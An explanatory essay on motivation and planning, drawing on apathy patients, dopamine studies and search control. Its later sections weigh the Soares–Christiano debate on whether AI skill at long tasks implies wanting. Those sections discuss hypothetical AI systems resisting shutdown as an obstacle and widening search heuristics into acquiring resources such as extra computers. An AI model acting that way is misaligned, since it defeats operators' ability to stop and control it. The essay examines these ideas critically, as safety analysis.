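
*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. He woke after 15 days in a coma with no drive at all, and when doctors asked, he said that his mind was completely empty. L-dopa did not help, even at much higher doses, and neither did an antidepressant.

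Three years later he had partly recovered without effective treatment. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly, and said he had more feelings and thoughts and was dreaming again. On a 24-point scale of motivational problems, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since month 15. His score for *apragmatism*, difficulty carrying out purposeful activity, had improved by only 15%. He still needed other people to direct him in anything complex.

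His test results changed much less than his drive:

| Test | Month 15 | Month 36 | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with patterns (Raven's matrices) | 99 | 92 | 100 ± 15 |
| Card-sorting categories found (modified Wisconsin test) | 2 | 3 | 5 ± 1 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 3 | 9 | 16 ± 5 |
| Naming ink colours of conflicting words (Stroop test) | 16 | 29 | 45 ± 10 |
| Sorting rules correctly named (California test) | 2 | 3 | 14 ± 2 |
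| Words recalled after a delay, without cues | 5 | 3 | 14 ± 1.5 |
| Words recalled after a delay, with and without cues | 14 | 14 | 15 ± 1 |

If LD had struggled to plan only because he lacked drive, his planning should have recovered when his drive did. It mostly did not, so he probably had a separate problem with *executive functions*, the abilities that organise and control thinking. But the separation is less clear than Riveros and colleagues suggest, because he produced three times as many words at month 36 as at month 15, and his Stroop score nearly doubled. One cannot directly compare these changes with a 75% improvement on a rating scale.

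In 2000, Engelborghs and colleagues described a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay station between the basal ganglia and the cortex. The strokes left him indifferent, idle and without thoughts. At first his memory and abstract reasoning suffered too. Those problems gradually disappeared over the next year, but his inertia did not. Each morning he stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get up and dress, and then he either went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day.

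Riveros and colleagues also compare LD with two patients who had more selective damage. Mori and colleagues (1996) reported a patient with damage to the lower part of the globus pallidus who lost motivation but had no executive problems. Haaxma and colleagues (1993) reported one with damage to the upper part who had executive problems but no loss of self-activation. The two patients form a double dissociation of the kind Teuber asked for. Under the usual assumptions, that rules out a single quantity, such as general brain health, behind both abilities. The two cases also fit LD's scans, which showed damage mostly in the upper part of the striatum and little in the lower part.

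However, the site of damage does not reliably predict the symptoms. Miller and colleagues described a patient in 2006 who had damage to the lower globus pallidus and normal executive functions, but became hopeless and guilty instead of blank. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a 1994 review of published cases by Bhatia and Marsden, found *abulia*, a marked loss of initiative, in only 28% of people with caudate damage. The figure for the putamen and globus pallidus was 10%. The stroke patient in *Disrupted auto activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* had both auto-activation deficit and executive problems, and also made up false memories.

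Damage on both sides seems to matter more than the exact site. One of Habib's patients did not develop the syndrome after a stroke in the right caudate nucleus, but did several years later, after a second stroke damaged fibres in the opposite frontal lobe. Habib concludes that the frontal cortex, striatum, globus pallidus and thalamus form a loop on each side, and that the syndrome follows when both loops break, wherever the breaks are.

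### Three ways to do nothing

Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, divide apathy into three kinds. In *emotional-affective* apathy, feelings about an outcome no longer guide behaviour. In *cognitive* apathy, people have trouble working out the steps of a plan. In *auto-activation* apathy, the most severe kind, people cannot start thoughts or actions on their own but do much better with outside prompting. For example, three people might stay at home when they ought to drive to the hospital. The first does not feel that it matters, the second cannot work out the route, and the third could feel that it matters and work out the route if somebody asked.

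According to Levy and Dubois, auto-activation deficit usually follows damage, on both sides of the brain, to the parts of the internal globus pallidus that serve emotion and thinking. The basal ganglia normally amplify the relevant signal so that the frontal cortex can pick it out. Without that amplification, the cortex is worse at selecting, starting, maintaining and changing programmes of action. A spoken request might still prompt a response because its signal is already strong.

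This account differs from the one the grip experiment suggests. If Schmidt's patients had lost only the link between valuing and effort, they would belong with the emotional-affective kind. But if Levy and Dubois are right, the damage affects a stage that both wanting and planning rely on, so such patients are poor examples of a planner who lacks wanting. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose something similar when they compare the syndrome to freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease, in which a person suddenly cannot take the next step. On that view, a patient could value an outcome and know how to get it, and still be unable to begin.

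### Whether the planner was intact

The professor badly failed the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. The examiner has a rule in mind, such as matching by colour, and tells the player only whether each choice is right. The professor had not found the rule after 50 cards, although a person who tried the three obvious rules in turn would need perhaps ten.

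His strokes may have damaged his ability to think up and test hypotheses. Or he may still have had the ability but felt no urge to use it, so that when the examiner said "wrong" he carried on as before. LD's case favours the first explanation, since he found only one more category after much of his drive had returned. KD's favours the second, since he discovered the winning gamble during his first session on L-dopa. Both explanations count against the idea of an intact planner, because a planner has to come up with candidates before it can evaluate them. If coming up with them takes motivation, then motivation is part of planning.

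Not every patient fails in this way. Mori's patient had no executive problem, and the retired police officer was only moderately impaired on the same test. So a person may be able to lose drive and keep the ability to test hypotheses. But passing a test shows only that someone can do it under test conditions, which are unusually helpful to these patients.

During an intelligence test, the examiner provides much of the initiative these patients lack by telling them what to find and when to begin, then giving them the next question as soon as they finish the last. Scientific American notes that patients pass tests of intelligence and memory as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue. Four months after his overdose, LD had so little initiative that his examiners could complete only part of their tests. By month 15 he could get through them all, and his score for reasoning with patterns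 was average. What he did unaided at month 4 would have suggested that he could not reason at all.

On a memory test, he recalled 5 words on his own after a delay at month 15 and 3 at month 36. A healthy person would recall about 14. With cues, such as a word's category, he reached a total of 14 both times. He had stored the words but could not retrieve most of them without help. A planner with the same weakness might have every road in town stored but fail to retrieve the ring road when the bridge is closed.

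These patients probably also still want some things. The professor made himself get up in the morning and did things "just because I ought to", which sounds like a weak cognitive desire. PJ rated pleasant pictures as worth wanting. Mr. M swam up when he saw his daughter. They have mostly lost incentive salience, the pull that makes a person reach for something, along with the feeling of desire and the tendency to keep going when nobody is watching. Their reports of an empty mind may also be unreliable, because the examiner always asks afterwards, and a person who had a faint thought and forgot it would give the same answer as one who had none.

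This evidence comes from a small and unrepresentative group of patients. Wasp venom, carbon monoxide, strokes, tumours and overdoses each damage the brain differently, and a lack of oxygen rarely injures just one part of it. LD's scans also showed reduced blood flow in his frontal lobes and shrinkage of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Habib writes that most patients with the syndrome have other cognitive problems too. Doctors are more likely to publish the exceptional cases, where intelligence seems intact, than the many others where all abilities are somewhat impaired.

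### How far one instruction goes

Prompting does not always work. Habib notes that some patients fail to respond properly even to outside stimulation, and Leu-Semenescu and colleagues call the deficit only partially reversible. When prompting does work, the effect soon wears off. The salesman stopped whatever he was doing as soon as the encouragement stopped, and Mr. M went back to the couch once he was on his own.

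The tasks that patients manage after a prompt are therefore mostly short or familiar, as teaching was for the professor. Long tasks are different because the first instruction cannot cover everything that will come up. Claiming unemployment benefit means finding the right form, getting the documents, noticing that no reply has come and deciding to chase it. KD had a normal IQ and could surely have answered a question about any of these steps, but he never made the claim. Nobody knows whether he would have finished it if a friend had got him started.

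None of these studies tested that. Researchers could test it by giving a patient a task lasting several days and varying the kind of help. If the patient needs only to hear "carry on" every half hour, the patient can still plan but lacks a prompt to continue, which an alarm clock could supply. If a helper has to say "now ring the office and ask about the form", the helper is doing part of the planning.

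LD's card-sorting results hint at the second possibility. When his examiners gave explicit cues about how to sort the cards, he scored 24 at both visits, slightly above the typical 23. With more abstract cues, he scored 17 at month 15 and 22 at month 36, against a typical 20. With no cues, he made 8 correct sorts at month 15 and 12 at month 36, against a typical 15. At month 15, when he had little drive, he came closer to normal the more of the answer the examiners gave him. By month 36, he needed only an abstract cue to reach a normal score, but he still did better with a cue than without one.

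## What motivation does inside planning itself

LD sorted cards better when his examiners told him what to look for. They were choosing which possibilities he should think about, which a healthy person has to do unaided. This is the basis of the best argument from neuroscience against the possibility of a planner without wants. Planning is a series of mental actions, such as recalling a road, imagining a turn, comparing it with another and giving up. Something has to choose, sustain and stop these actions, and in people that seems to depend heavily on motivation.

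### Too many plans to finish

A planner that has ten options at each step and looks six steps ahead faces 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences. A person considering one every second, without sleeping, would need eleven and a half days. A practical planner therefore has to judge most sequences before finishing them. It could score the ten first steps, keep the best two, score ten continuations of each, and again keep the best two, repeating this through the sixth step. That takes only 10 + 5 × 20 = 110 evaluations, but it will miss the best plan if that plan starts badly.

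*Search control* means deciding which possibilities to think about next and when to stop thinking. A route planner can do this with simple sums. For each unfinished route, it adds the minutes used so far to the fewest minutes that could remain, such as the time a car would take in a straight line at top speed. Suppose the route over the bridge has used 5 minutes and needs at least 6 more, while the ring road has used 4 and needs at least 11. The program extends the bridge route first because its total is 11 minutes and the ring road's is 15. Once it has a complete route of 12 minutes and no unfinished route could be faster, it stops.

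The figure of a million overstates the difficulty of some problems. Many sequences pass through the same places, so a planner can work out the best route onward from each place once and reuse the answer. With a thousand junctions and ten exits from each, looking six steps ahead takes at most 60,000 calculations. But this only works if the planner starts with a manageable list of possible situations, as a driver does with junctions. Somebody planning a change of career has no such list.

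### Choosing what to remember

The hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when a rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Researchers call this *replay*, and the path can lead forward from where the rat is or back the way it came. *Exploring replay* describes a theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw about which memories an animal ought to replay. Their rule is

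priority = gain × need.

Need is how often the animal expects to be in the remembered place, with earlier visits counting for more. Gain is how much better its choice there would become:

gain = Σ [π_new(a) − π_old(a)] × Q_new(a).

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing action a before and after the replay, and Q_new is the action's value after the replay.

A driver hears that the bridge has closed, so the usual left turn now means a 30-minute trip. Thinking this through would switch the driver to the 17-minute ring road, a gain of 13 minutes. If the driver expects to reach that junction five times in the near future, thinking it through has a priority of 13 × 5 = 65. Working out a better way to the airport might save 40 minutes, but the driver has only a one-in-ten chance of going there soon, so its priority is 4. Going over the way home again has a priority of zero if it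 would not change any turn.

In simulated mazes, this rule produced much the same patterns as those recorded in rats. Before a run, replay mostly led forward, through places the animal was about to need. After an unexpected reward, it mostly led backward, because the new information could improve the choices the animal had just made if it faced them again. Some evidence from people also supports the rule. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful. After the choice, however, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often, which looks more like preserving memories than improving the next decision.

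To calculate the gain from a thought, as the rule requires, the animal would have to know what the thought will reveal before having it. Mattar and Daw offer the rule as a standard for efficient thinking and leave open how a brain could approximate it. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* suggests one answer. Its artificial network learned when planning was worthwhile, so it could decide whether to plan without working out the plan first. The network's imagined routes closely resembled replay recorded from rats in a similar maze.

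In both accounts, value is part of thinking as well as a way to judge finished plans. If every outcome were worth the same to the animal, every gain would be zero and no memory would be more useful to replay than another. But the values in the driver's example are only minutes, so a route planner has the ranking of outcomes that the formula requires.

### Stopping at a loss

People also use value to decide where to stop looking ahead. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two moves leading out of it, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. Volunteers had to make two to eight moves, giving 4 to 256 possible sequences (*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*). On half the trials, they had to choose the entire sequence before making any move.

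Some moves incurred a large loss, which was 70, 100 or 140 depending on the group. The largest gain was 140 for everyone, and it sometimes came right after the large loss. The group that could lose 140 earned no less by avoiding the loss, because there was always an equally good sequence without it. The other two groups earned less if they refused to consider sequences that included the loss.

They often refused anyway. The researchers modelled this by supposing that a person stops thinking after each move with some probability p and treats everything beyond as worth nothing:

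value of a move = r + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation,

where r is what the move itself wins or loses. They allowed p to be higher after a large loss. Suppose one path loses 70 and then wins 140, for a total of +70, and another wins 20 and then loses 20, for a total of zero. Someone who always looks to the end takes the first path. If p is 0.6 after a large loss, however, the first path seems to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and the second looks better.

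Most of the volunteers were more likely to *prune* a branch, dropping it without following it to the end, after a large loss than after other moves. They did so about as often when pruning lost them money as when it didn't. They also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not account for the whole effect. None was clinically depressed, but those with more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning can be a reflex, in which an imagined loss stops a train of thought much as a real threat can make an animal freeze.

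This is good evidence that reactions to value steer the search in people. It is weaker evidence that planning needs such reactions, because the reflex made the volunteers in two of the groups worse at the task. Pruning saves effort, and a large enough problem requires some form of it, but a chess program can prune without a reflex. Once it has found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject a second move as soon as it finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook for nothing. It doesn't need to check the opponent's other replies, because they could only make the second move worse.

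### Whether thinking is worth the effort

Someone who knows how to plan may still be unwilling to, because thinking is tiring. According to *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, Andrew Westbrook and colleagues found in 2020 that young adults who make dopamine slowly were less willing to do demanding mental work than those who make it quickly. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, made the slow producers more willing. It blocks the reabsorption of dopamine and a related chemical, noradrenaline, so both stay active for longer.

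The proposed explanation is that dopamine in the striatum makes people give more weight to the benefits of mental work and less to the effort. Suppose a driver rates the benefit of finding a detour at 6 and the effort at 8, and so does not look for one. If dopamine raises the weight on the benefit by a quarter and lowers the weight on the effort by a quarter, the benefit counts as 7.5 and the effort as 6, so the driver works out the detour, using the same map and reasoning ability as before.

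In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) later looked at what people do with the extra willingness. Their 100 participants learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture. People could hold the answers in mind when a set had two pictures, but had to rely more on slow learning from repeated reward when it had five. People who produced dopamine faster seemed to rely more on working memory, although this result was not significant in every analysis. Sulpiride, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors, made people rely less on working memory and made their memories fade faster. Methylphenidate sped up learning from repeated reward and reduced people's tendency to value pictures less if they came from harder sets.

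*Neurochemical drivers of effort* reports that patients with Parkinson's disease avoid demanding mental tasks less when they take dopamine medication, even when they stand to win nothing. So dopamine does more than make a prize more attractive. KD, the patient who never claimed his unemployment benefit, may have been averse to mental effort as well as uninterested in money. Someone like this can still plan, and something outside them could in principle supply the willingness, as an examiner does. Willingness and ability are harder to separate in the sulpiride result, because the drug appears to have impaired the memory that people plan with.

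### Does more dopamine mean more planning?

Wunderlich and colleagues gave the most direct evidence that dopamine promotes planning. Their 18 volunteers, all men, played a two-step game once on 150 milligrams of L-dopa and once on a placebo. Fourteen of them gave more weight to model-based choice on L-dopa than on the placebo. The change was clearest after unrewarded trials, when a player has most reason to reconsider. Their speed of learning from reward did not change, which counts against the idea that L-dopa increased planning merely by disrupting the model-free system.

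Later studies gave less clear results. In *L-DOPA reduces model-free control of behavior by attenuating the transfer of value* (2019), L-DOPA weakened model-free choice, but model-based choice rose only in people with high working-memory capacity. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, gave the same dose to 62 people and found no significant change in either kind of choice.

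The study did find a subtler effect. In its game, each vehicle visited two destinations, where players might win money, and different vehicles shared destinations. On some trials, the player picked a pair of vehicles and an unseen ghost chose one of the two. The player first saw the destination that both vehicles visited, which did not reveal the ghost's choice, and then one that only the ghost's vehicle visited. A player who remembered which vehicles went where could then work out which one the ghost had chosen. On L-dopa, people were better at crediting that vehicle with the reward. They were using their world-model to decide what to learn from the past, but they were not planning more. It is hard to distinguish this kind of learning from planning in the older two-step game, so some of the planning in Wunderlich's study may have been such learning.

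In *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*, Mikus, Korb and colleagues (2022) tested 112 people, 38 of whom took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine D2 and D3 receptors. The drug increased model-based choice relative to model-free choice. If dopamine simply increased planning, blocking its receptors should have had the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex help people keep a goal in mind while D2 activity disrupts it, so blocking D2 receptors makes the goal more stable. But sulpiride also blocks D2 receptors, and in Westbrook's study it made working memory less reliable.

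Dopamine plays some part in planning, but the effect of slightly raising or lowering it in healthy people seems to depend on the person, the receptors and what counts as planning in the task. Dopamine could help by making people want the reward more or by supporting memory directly, and these experiments cannot show which.

### Reasoning well and deciding badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Many did well on tests of intelligence and memory and could describe sensible solutions to other people's problems, but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. When Damasio offered one patient two dates for his next appointment, the man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio finally suggested the second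 date, and the patient accepted it at once.

This patient could easily produce considerations but had trouble stopping. Damasio proposed that healthy people attach *somatic markers* to their options, which are bodily feelings, or the brain's re-creation of them, left over from good and bad experiences. A bad feeling rules out an option before a person has reasoned about it, and a good one draws attention to another. If he is right, people use emotion to choose among options, as a route planner uses total travel time.

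Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Each card from two of the decks wins $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Each card from the other two decks wins only $50, but losses total $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the winning decks, while the patients kept returning to the losing ones. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a losing deck, and according to the researchers this started before the players could explain what was wrong with it. The patients did not sweat in advance, and some kept choosing the losing decks even after working out that those decks were bad.

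In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players but asked them much more detailed questions during play. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough about the decks to explain their choices, and some knew which decks were better before they acted on it. The original questions had been too vague to detect this knowledge. So the task does not show that feelings guide people to the right deck before they know which it is. Damasio's group replied that feelings could still be necessary to turn knowledge into good choices, and the patients who knew better but chose badly fit that view.

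The bad decks, however, pay well for the first few cards, so everyone learns to like them and then has to change their mind. Maia and McClelland suggested a simpler explanation for the patients' poor choices, that they might have trouble with this reversal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage played normally. That result is hard to explain if good choices require feelings that these patients lack.

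More recent work gives a better reason to connect this part of the brain with search. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, 30 patients played Four-in-a-Row, a board game in which players try to line up four pieces. They planned worse than the comparison groups, tended to overlook relevant information and did not look as far ahead. The groups did not differ on a simpler two-step task, but this is weak evidence because even the healthy players showed no sign of planning in it. The Four-in-a-Row results suggest that the damage affected how patients searched as well as how they valued the options they found, but do not show that a lack of emotion caused the impairment.

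### A signal that keeps or discards each thought

In one hypothesis from AI safety research, a single signal, *valence*, controls the whole planning process. The hypothesis divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and starts life with almost no knowledge. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes largely specify. The hypothesis also includes the short-range and long-range forecasts that might explain the difference between the salt rats and the thirsty rats.

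In this model, thinking works roughly as follows. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll drive over the bridge". Hundreds or thousands of small predictors each estimate one thing about it, such as whether it will soon lead to pain, a salty taste or tears. One predictor estimates how good the thought is overall. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with information about hunger, pain and so on, and sends back a valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can move muscles and bring up further thoughts. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

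This is a search in which options mostly come one at a time, because each thought occupies so much of the cortex that two cannot easily run at once. The driver thinks of the bridge, then of the ring road, and keeps thinking of whichever seems better. Rats at a fork in a maze seem to do something similar, since their place cells represent first one path and then the other.

Valence also has to get a person from an idle wish to a finished plan. Someone who would like to visit an aunt in hospital might daydream about it, look up the route, decide to go and pick up the car keys. In the past, thoughts like the later ones have more often been followed closely by something good, so the predictor learns to score them higher, and each step towards leaving the house feels slightly better than the one before. The predictor also has to favour real plans over fantasies. Otherwise people would be expected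 to daydream and never leave, because picturing the aunt's smile is far more vivid than finding change for the parking meter. The proposed explanation is that the brain must contain some signal that distinguishes plans from fantasies, which the predictor can learn to use. This is plausible, but the model has no account of what the signal is.

The hypothesis implies that a brain-like system without valence could neither plan nor discover anything. Predicting its sensory input would teach it what tends to follow what, but nothing would make one thought more worth having than another. A game-playing program trained on a reward that is always zero will make random moves forever. On this view a beginner also needs curiosity, but an expert may not. Someone trying to invent a better solar cell can seek out surprises simply because surprises have helped before.

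Much of the case for this hypothesis rests on introspection and on general knowledge of how learning programs work, though it also fits a good deal of the evidence, including the blank minds of people with auto-activation deficit. The hypothesis combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that something must score thoughts while they are still unfinished. This is very hard to deny for any open-ended problem, because there are too many possible lines of thought to finish them all. The second is that the scores ultimately come from innate drives about food, pain, company and status. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't follow from the need to score unfinished thoughts.

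### From search control to goals about the world

A chess program shows how different the two claims can be. A typical position offers about thirty moves, so the program cannot follow every line to checkmate. Instead, it looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. In the simplest version, a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. These scores determine which lines the program pursues, which it drops and what it finally plays. They meet every requirement in the argument from search control, and they refer only to the board. The program does not try to distract its opponent or stop anyone from switching it off, because its scores cover neither.

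The program pursues a goal, because it selects moves for their effects on the game. A defender of the argument could therefore fairly say that it supports the first claim. But it shows that a planner can value some thoughts over others without caring how the world turns out. A route planner that only displays its answer is a clearer case, since it scores unfinished routes without pursuing even that kind of goal.

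People are different because the same brain systems appear to guide both their thinking and their behaviour. An imagined loss stopped the volunteers' thinking much as a real loss might have stopped their behaviour. Planning probably evolved from brain systems that already existed, whereas an engineer could use separate systems for the two jobs. But the problems for which planners would be most useful, such as scientific research, have no scoring rule as good as counting pieces in a board game, so the system would have to learn which lines of thought are promising. What it learns depends on what its training rewards.

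In the six-box game, volunteers sometimes followed a learned score after it had stopped being useful. Moving from box 6 to box 1 lost 20 but made it possible to win 140 on the next move, so volunteers with at least two moves left did it 90% of the time. With only one move left, going to box 1 was a mistake, because the other move would have won 20, but they still did it on about 40% of those trials. They had come to value box 1 itself, although it was useful only for reaching another box.

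A mistake like that affects only the game, because the volunteers could only move between boxes. A search heuristic could become a wider goal if its scores apply to events outside the problem and the planner can cause those events. The goal is more likely to last if the planner also keeps the scores between tasks. Suppose a program learns that lines of thought that begin with fresh traffic data tend to end in better routes. If it can only read a stored table, the lesson changes the order in which it reads the table. If it can also send messages, the lesson gives it a reason to request more road sensors, and if it keeps the lesson for every later query, it may go on requesting them when the routes no longer improve.

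Even a planner's decision about when to stop thinking can widen into a decision about acquiring resources. Chess programs spend more time on positions where further search is likely to change the move. As long as the clock is fixed, this is only good search control. But if the program could also score the option of renting a second computer, the same calculation that leads it to think for another minute could lead it to rent the computer.

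## Whether success at long tasks implies wanting

In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that a system good at long tasks must repeatedly find ways around obstacles, and that doing so amounts to wanting. For example, a program that is running out of time might rent a second computer. Soares was responding to people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He answered that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact.

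### From obstacles to wanting

The argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world throw up obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed reliably, a system has to get past each obstacle and then head for the same target as before.
3. Heading for the same target despite obstacles is what behaviourist wanting means.
4. So AI systems that get better at long tasks will also want more, in this sense.

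Step 3 is a definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which simple arithmetic supports. Suppose a task has 20 obstacles and a system has a 90% chance of recovering from each. It will finish only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To finish half the time, it needs a 96.6% chance of recovering from each obstacle, or 99.3% if there are 100 obstacles. A system that switched to a new target at every tenth setback would rarely finish a long task.

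The dopamine experiments do not affect this argument. Soares expects the details of human emotion to be specific to humans, and a machine could lack incentive salience and still meet his definition of wanting.

Soares adds two claims that matter more for safety but that he supports less fully. First, the system's target may not be the one its designers chose. People evolved to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends because, in ancestral conditions, pursuing these things led to many descendants. The invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. Second, a system skilled at getting past obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with more emphasis on training. They argue that developers who reward success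 at hard tasks will also reward the tenacity that success requires.

The step from overcoming ordinary obstacles to resisting shutdown is weaker than it looks. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a system needs to overcome only enough obstacles to reach its success rate. If it succeeds 90% of the time, it can be helpless against any set of obstacles that arise in no more than 10% of cases. Operators rarely switch a system off halfway through a job, so it could have an excellent record without being able or inclined to stop them. Soares would presumably answer that the skill is general, and that a system able to get round a thousand different obstacles will probably manage the next one. That is a reasonable guess about how skills generalise, but the four steps do not establish it.

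### Knowing how to get something without wanting it

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things but thought Soares had overstated the connection. He asked whether a system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X would answer just as well about Y. If so, it may simply be good at working out what leads to what, and want neither X nor Y. Similarly, the route planner can find the way to the hospital or the cinema without wanting to reach either.

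There are two kinds of goal here. A *goal taken from an instruction* is one that a system pursues only because somebody has asked for it, and drops when the request changes. A *goal held across instructions* keeps influencing what the system does whatever anyone has asked for. A system with both might choose the action a that maximises

U(a, g) + w × H(a),

where g is the instruction, U is how well the action fulfils it, H is how well the action serves the goal that does not depend on the instruction, and w is the weight of that goal. To succeed at long tasks, the system must be good at finding actions that score highly on U. Nothing in Soares's four steps requires w to be greater than zero.

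Christiano explained differently where a goal like H might come from. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want the reward itself, or something that regularly goes with it. On this account, the danger depends on training and grows with general competence, but long tasks are not especially important.

He also asked Soares to name a task that AI would not be able to do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such essays once AI had made research and development ten times faster. Someone replied with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, in which a model trained only on text written before 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. The model passes if it reaches the indirect answers that later thinkers reached, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. But this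 mainly tests original thought. A model could pass in one sitting, without meeting an obstacle or returning to a target, so the result would be weak evidence about wanting.

### Wanting what one is told to want

In 2023, language models could already suggest ways round obstacles when asked. If that counts as wanting, they wanted things, and Soares's observation that they did not is hard to understand. Christiano accused Soares's essay of switching between two meanings of "wanting". In the weak sense, any system that helps people achieve a long-term aim wants that aim more or less by definition. Arguments about dangerous AI need a stronger sense, in which people cannot change what the system wants by changing its prompt.

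Others in the discussion replied that wanting what one is told to want is still wanting. They agreed that a system would be very safe if people could read and change its goals, but said it would still have goals. They thought one should settle whether skill at long tasks implies wanting before asking whether people will be able to see and control what the system wants.

That is a fair defence of the essay's title, which claims only a correlation. It doesn't defend the text, where Soares calls skill at long tasks without wanting "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". His later warning about shutdown applies only to a system that keeps pursuing its goal when its operators want it to stop, and a system that takes its goal from an instruction need not do so.

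A related exchange concerned whether planning for an outcome ever requires wanting it. One person said that they could plan to destroy the world without wishing to do it. Another replied that this changed the subject from planning without wanting a particular outcome to planning without wanting anything. They said that someone who thinks up such a plan wants to answer the question, probably for some further reason. This is right about people, and it fits the evidence that motivation helps to drive human thought. But a planner built by engineers might have no further reason, just as the phone app has no purpose of its own in answering.

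The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by putting it inside a *scaffold*, a program that calls the model repeatedly, stores its results and carries out its actions. The scaffold can keep the goal in a file and prompt the model for the next step at every turn. The whole system then keeps working toward one goal, although the model may only be answering one question after another. Some commenters compared this to a company, which can pursue a ten-year plan with employees who think only about this week's work. A critic objected that the employees do want to satisfy their bosses. The reply was that wanting to please the boss this week is much less worrying than wanting the world to look a certain way in ten years.

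The comparison is reassuring as long as people write the scaffold and can read the intermediate goals. The commenter who made most of this argument conceded that it would not hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it.

A goal held across instructions can also be a good one. A later review of Soares's essay lists three ways AI could be good at long tasks without disaster. The system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims when they conflict. Its wanting might work in a way that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people might choose not to build systems that pursue long-term aims by themselves. In the formula, integrity belongs in H. A system with w at zero would have no such goal to stop it from carrying out a malicious instruction, so a developer might well prefer one that held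 some goals whatever it was told.

### Tasks that answer back

A task can be long without being the kind Soares has in mind. One of his examples was a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. Christiano noted that a writer could decide what will happen, write it down, and then plant hints of it in the earlier chapters. The task is long, but the characters do not disrupt the writer's plan. Similarly, a designer can finish the drawings for a power station before anyone pours concrete, but building it means dealing with late deliveries, bad weather and contractors who go bankrupt.

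Soares had explained elsewhere why it is often impossible to write a complete plan for a task in which each step depends on the response to the last. In chess, with about thirty moves available at each turn, a written plan covering every possible sequence of ten replies by the opponent would need 30¹⁰ branches, or about 590 trillion. A player who waits for each reply has to think about only ten positions. Scientific research is even harder to plan completely, because a surprising result can force a researcher to rethink what the experiment was about, and nobody can do that in advance for every possible result. A workable plan therefore has to include something that keeps thinking as events unfold.

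A system that keeps thinking about a task need not hold the goal itself. Several people asked why one could not ask a system the same question at every turn: given what has just happened, what is the best next move? The system could answer each time without any stake in the outcome. If a person or a scaffold supplies the question each time, the persistence comes from outside the system, as it came from outside the patients who could think only when somebody prompted them.

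One objection is that designing something can be as demanding as carrying out a long plan. To design a fusion power plant that works when people build it, a system must foresee the obstacles and revise its design around them. It may need to do this better than an agent would, because it can't observe the results and adjust. Its reasoning could then be much the same as an agent's, except that it would simulate the obstacles instead of meeting them. Behaviourist wanting would then be a poor guide to danger, because whether an observer saw it would depend on how people had connected the system to the world.

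### Telling the two kinds of goal apart

The dispute becomes easier to test if one asks what happens to a target when the circumstances change. A new instruction is the most informative change, and opposite instructions work especially well. Suppose a driverless car can reach the hospital by the bridge in 12 minutes or by a toll road in 14. It takes the toll road when someone asks for the fastest route. Its map may be wrong, or it may have a goal of its own that favours the toll road. Asking it for the slowest route separates the two:

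| Car | Asked for the fastest route | Asked for the slowest route |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map, no goal of its own | Bridge | Toll road |
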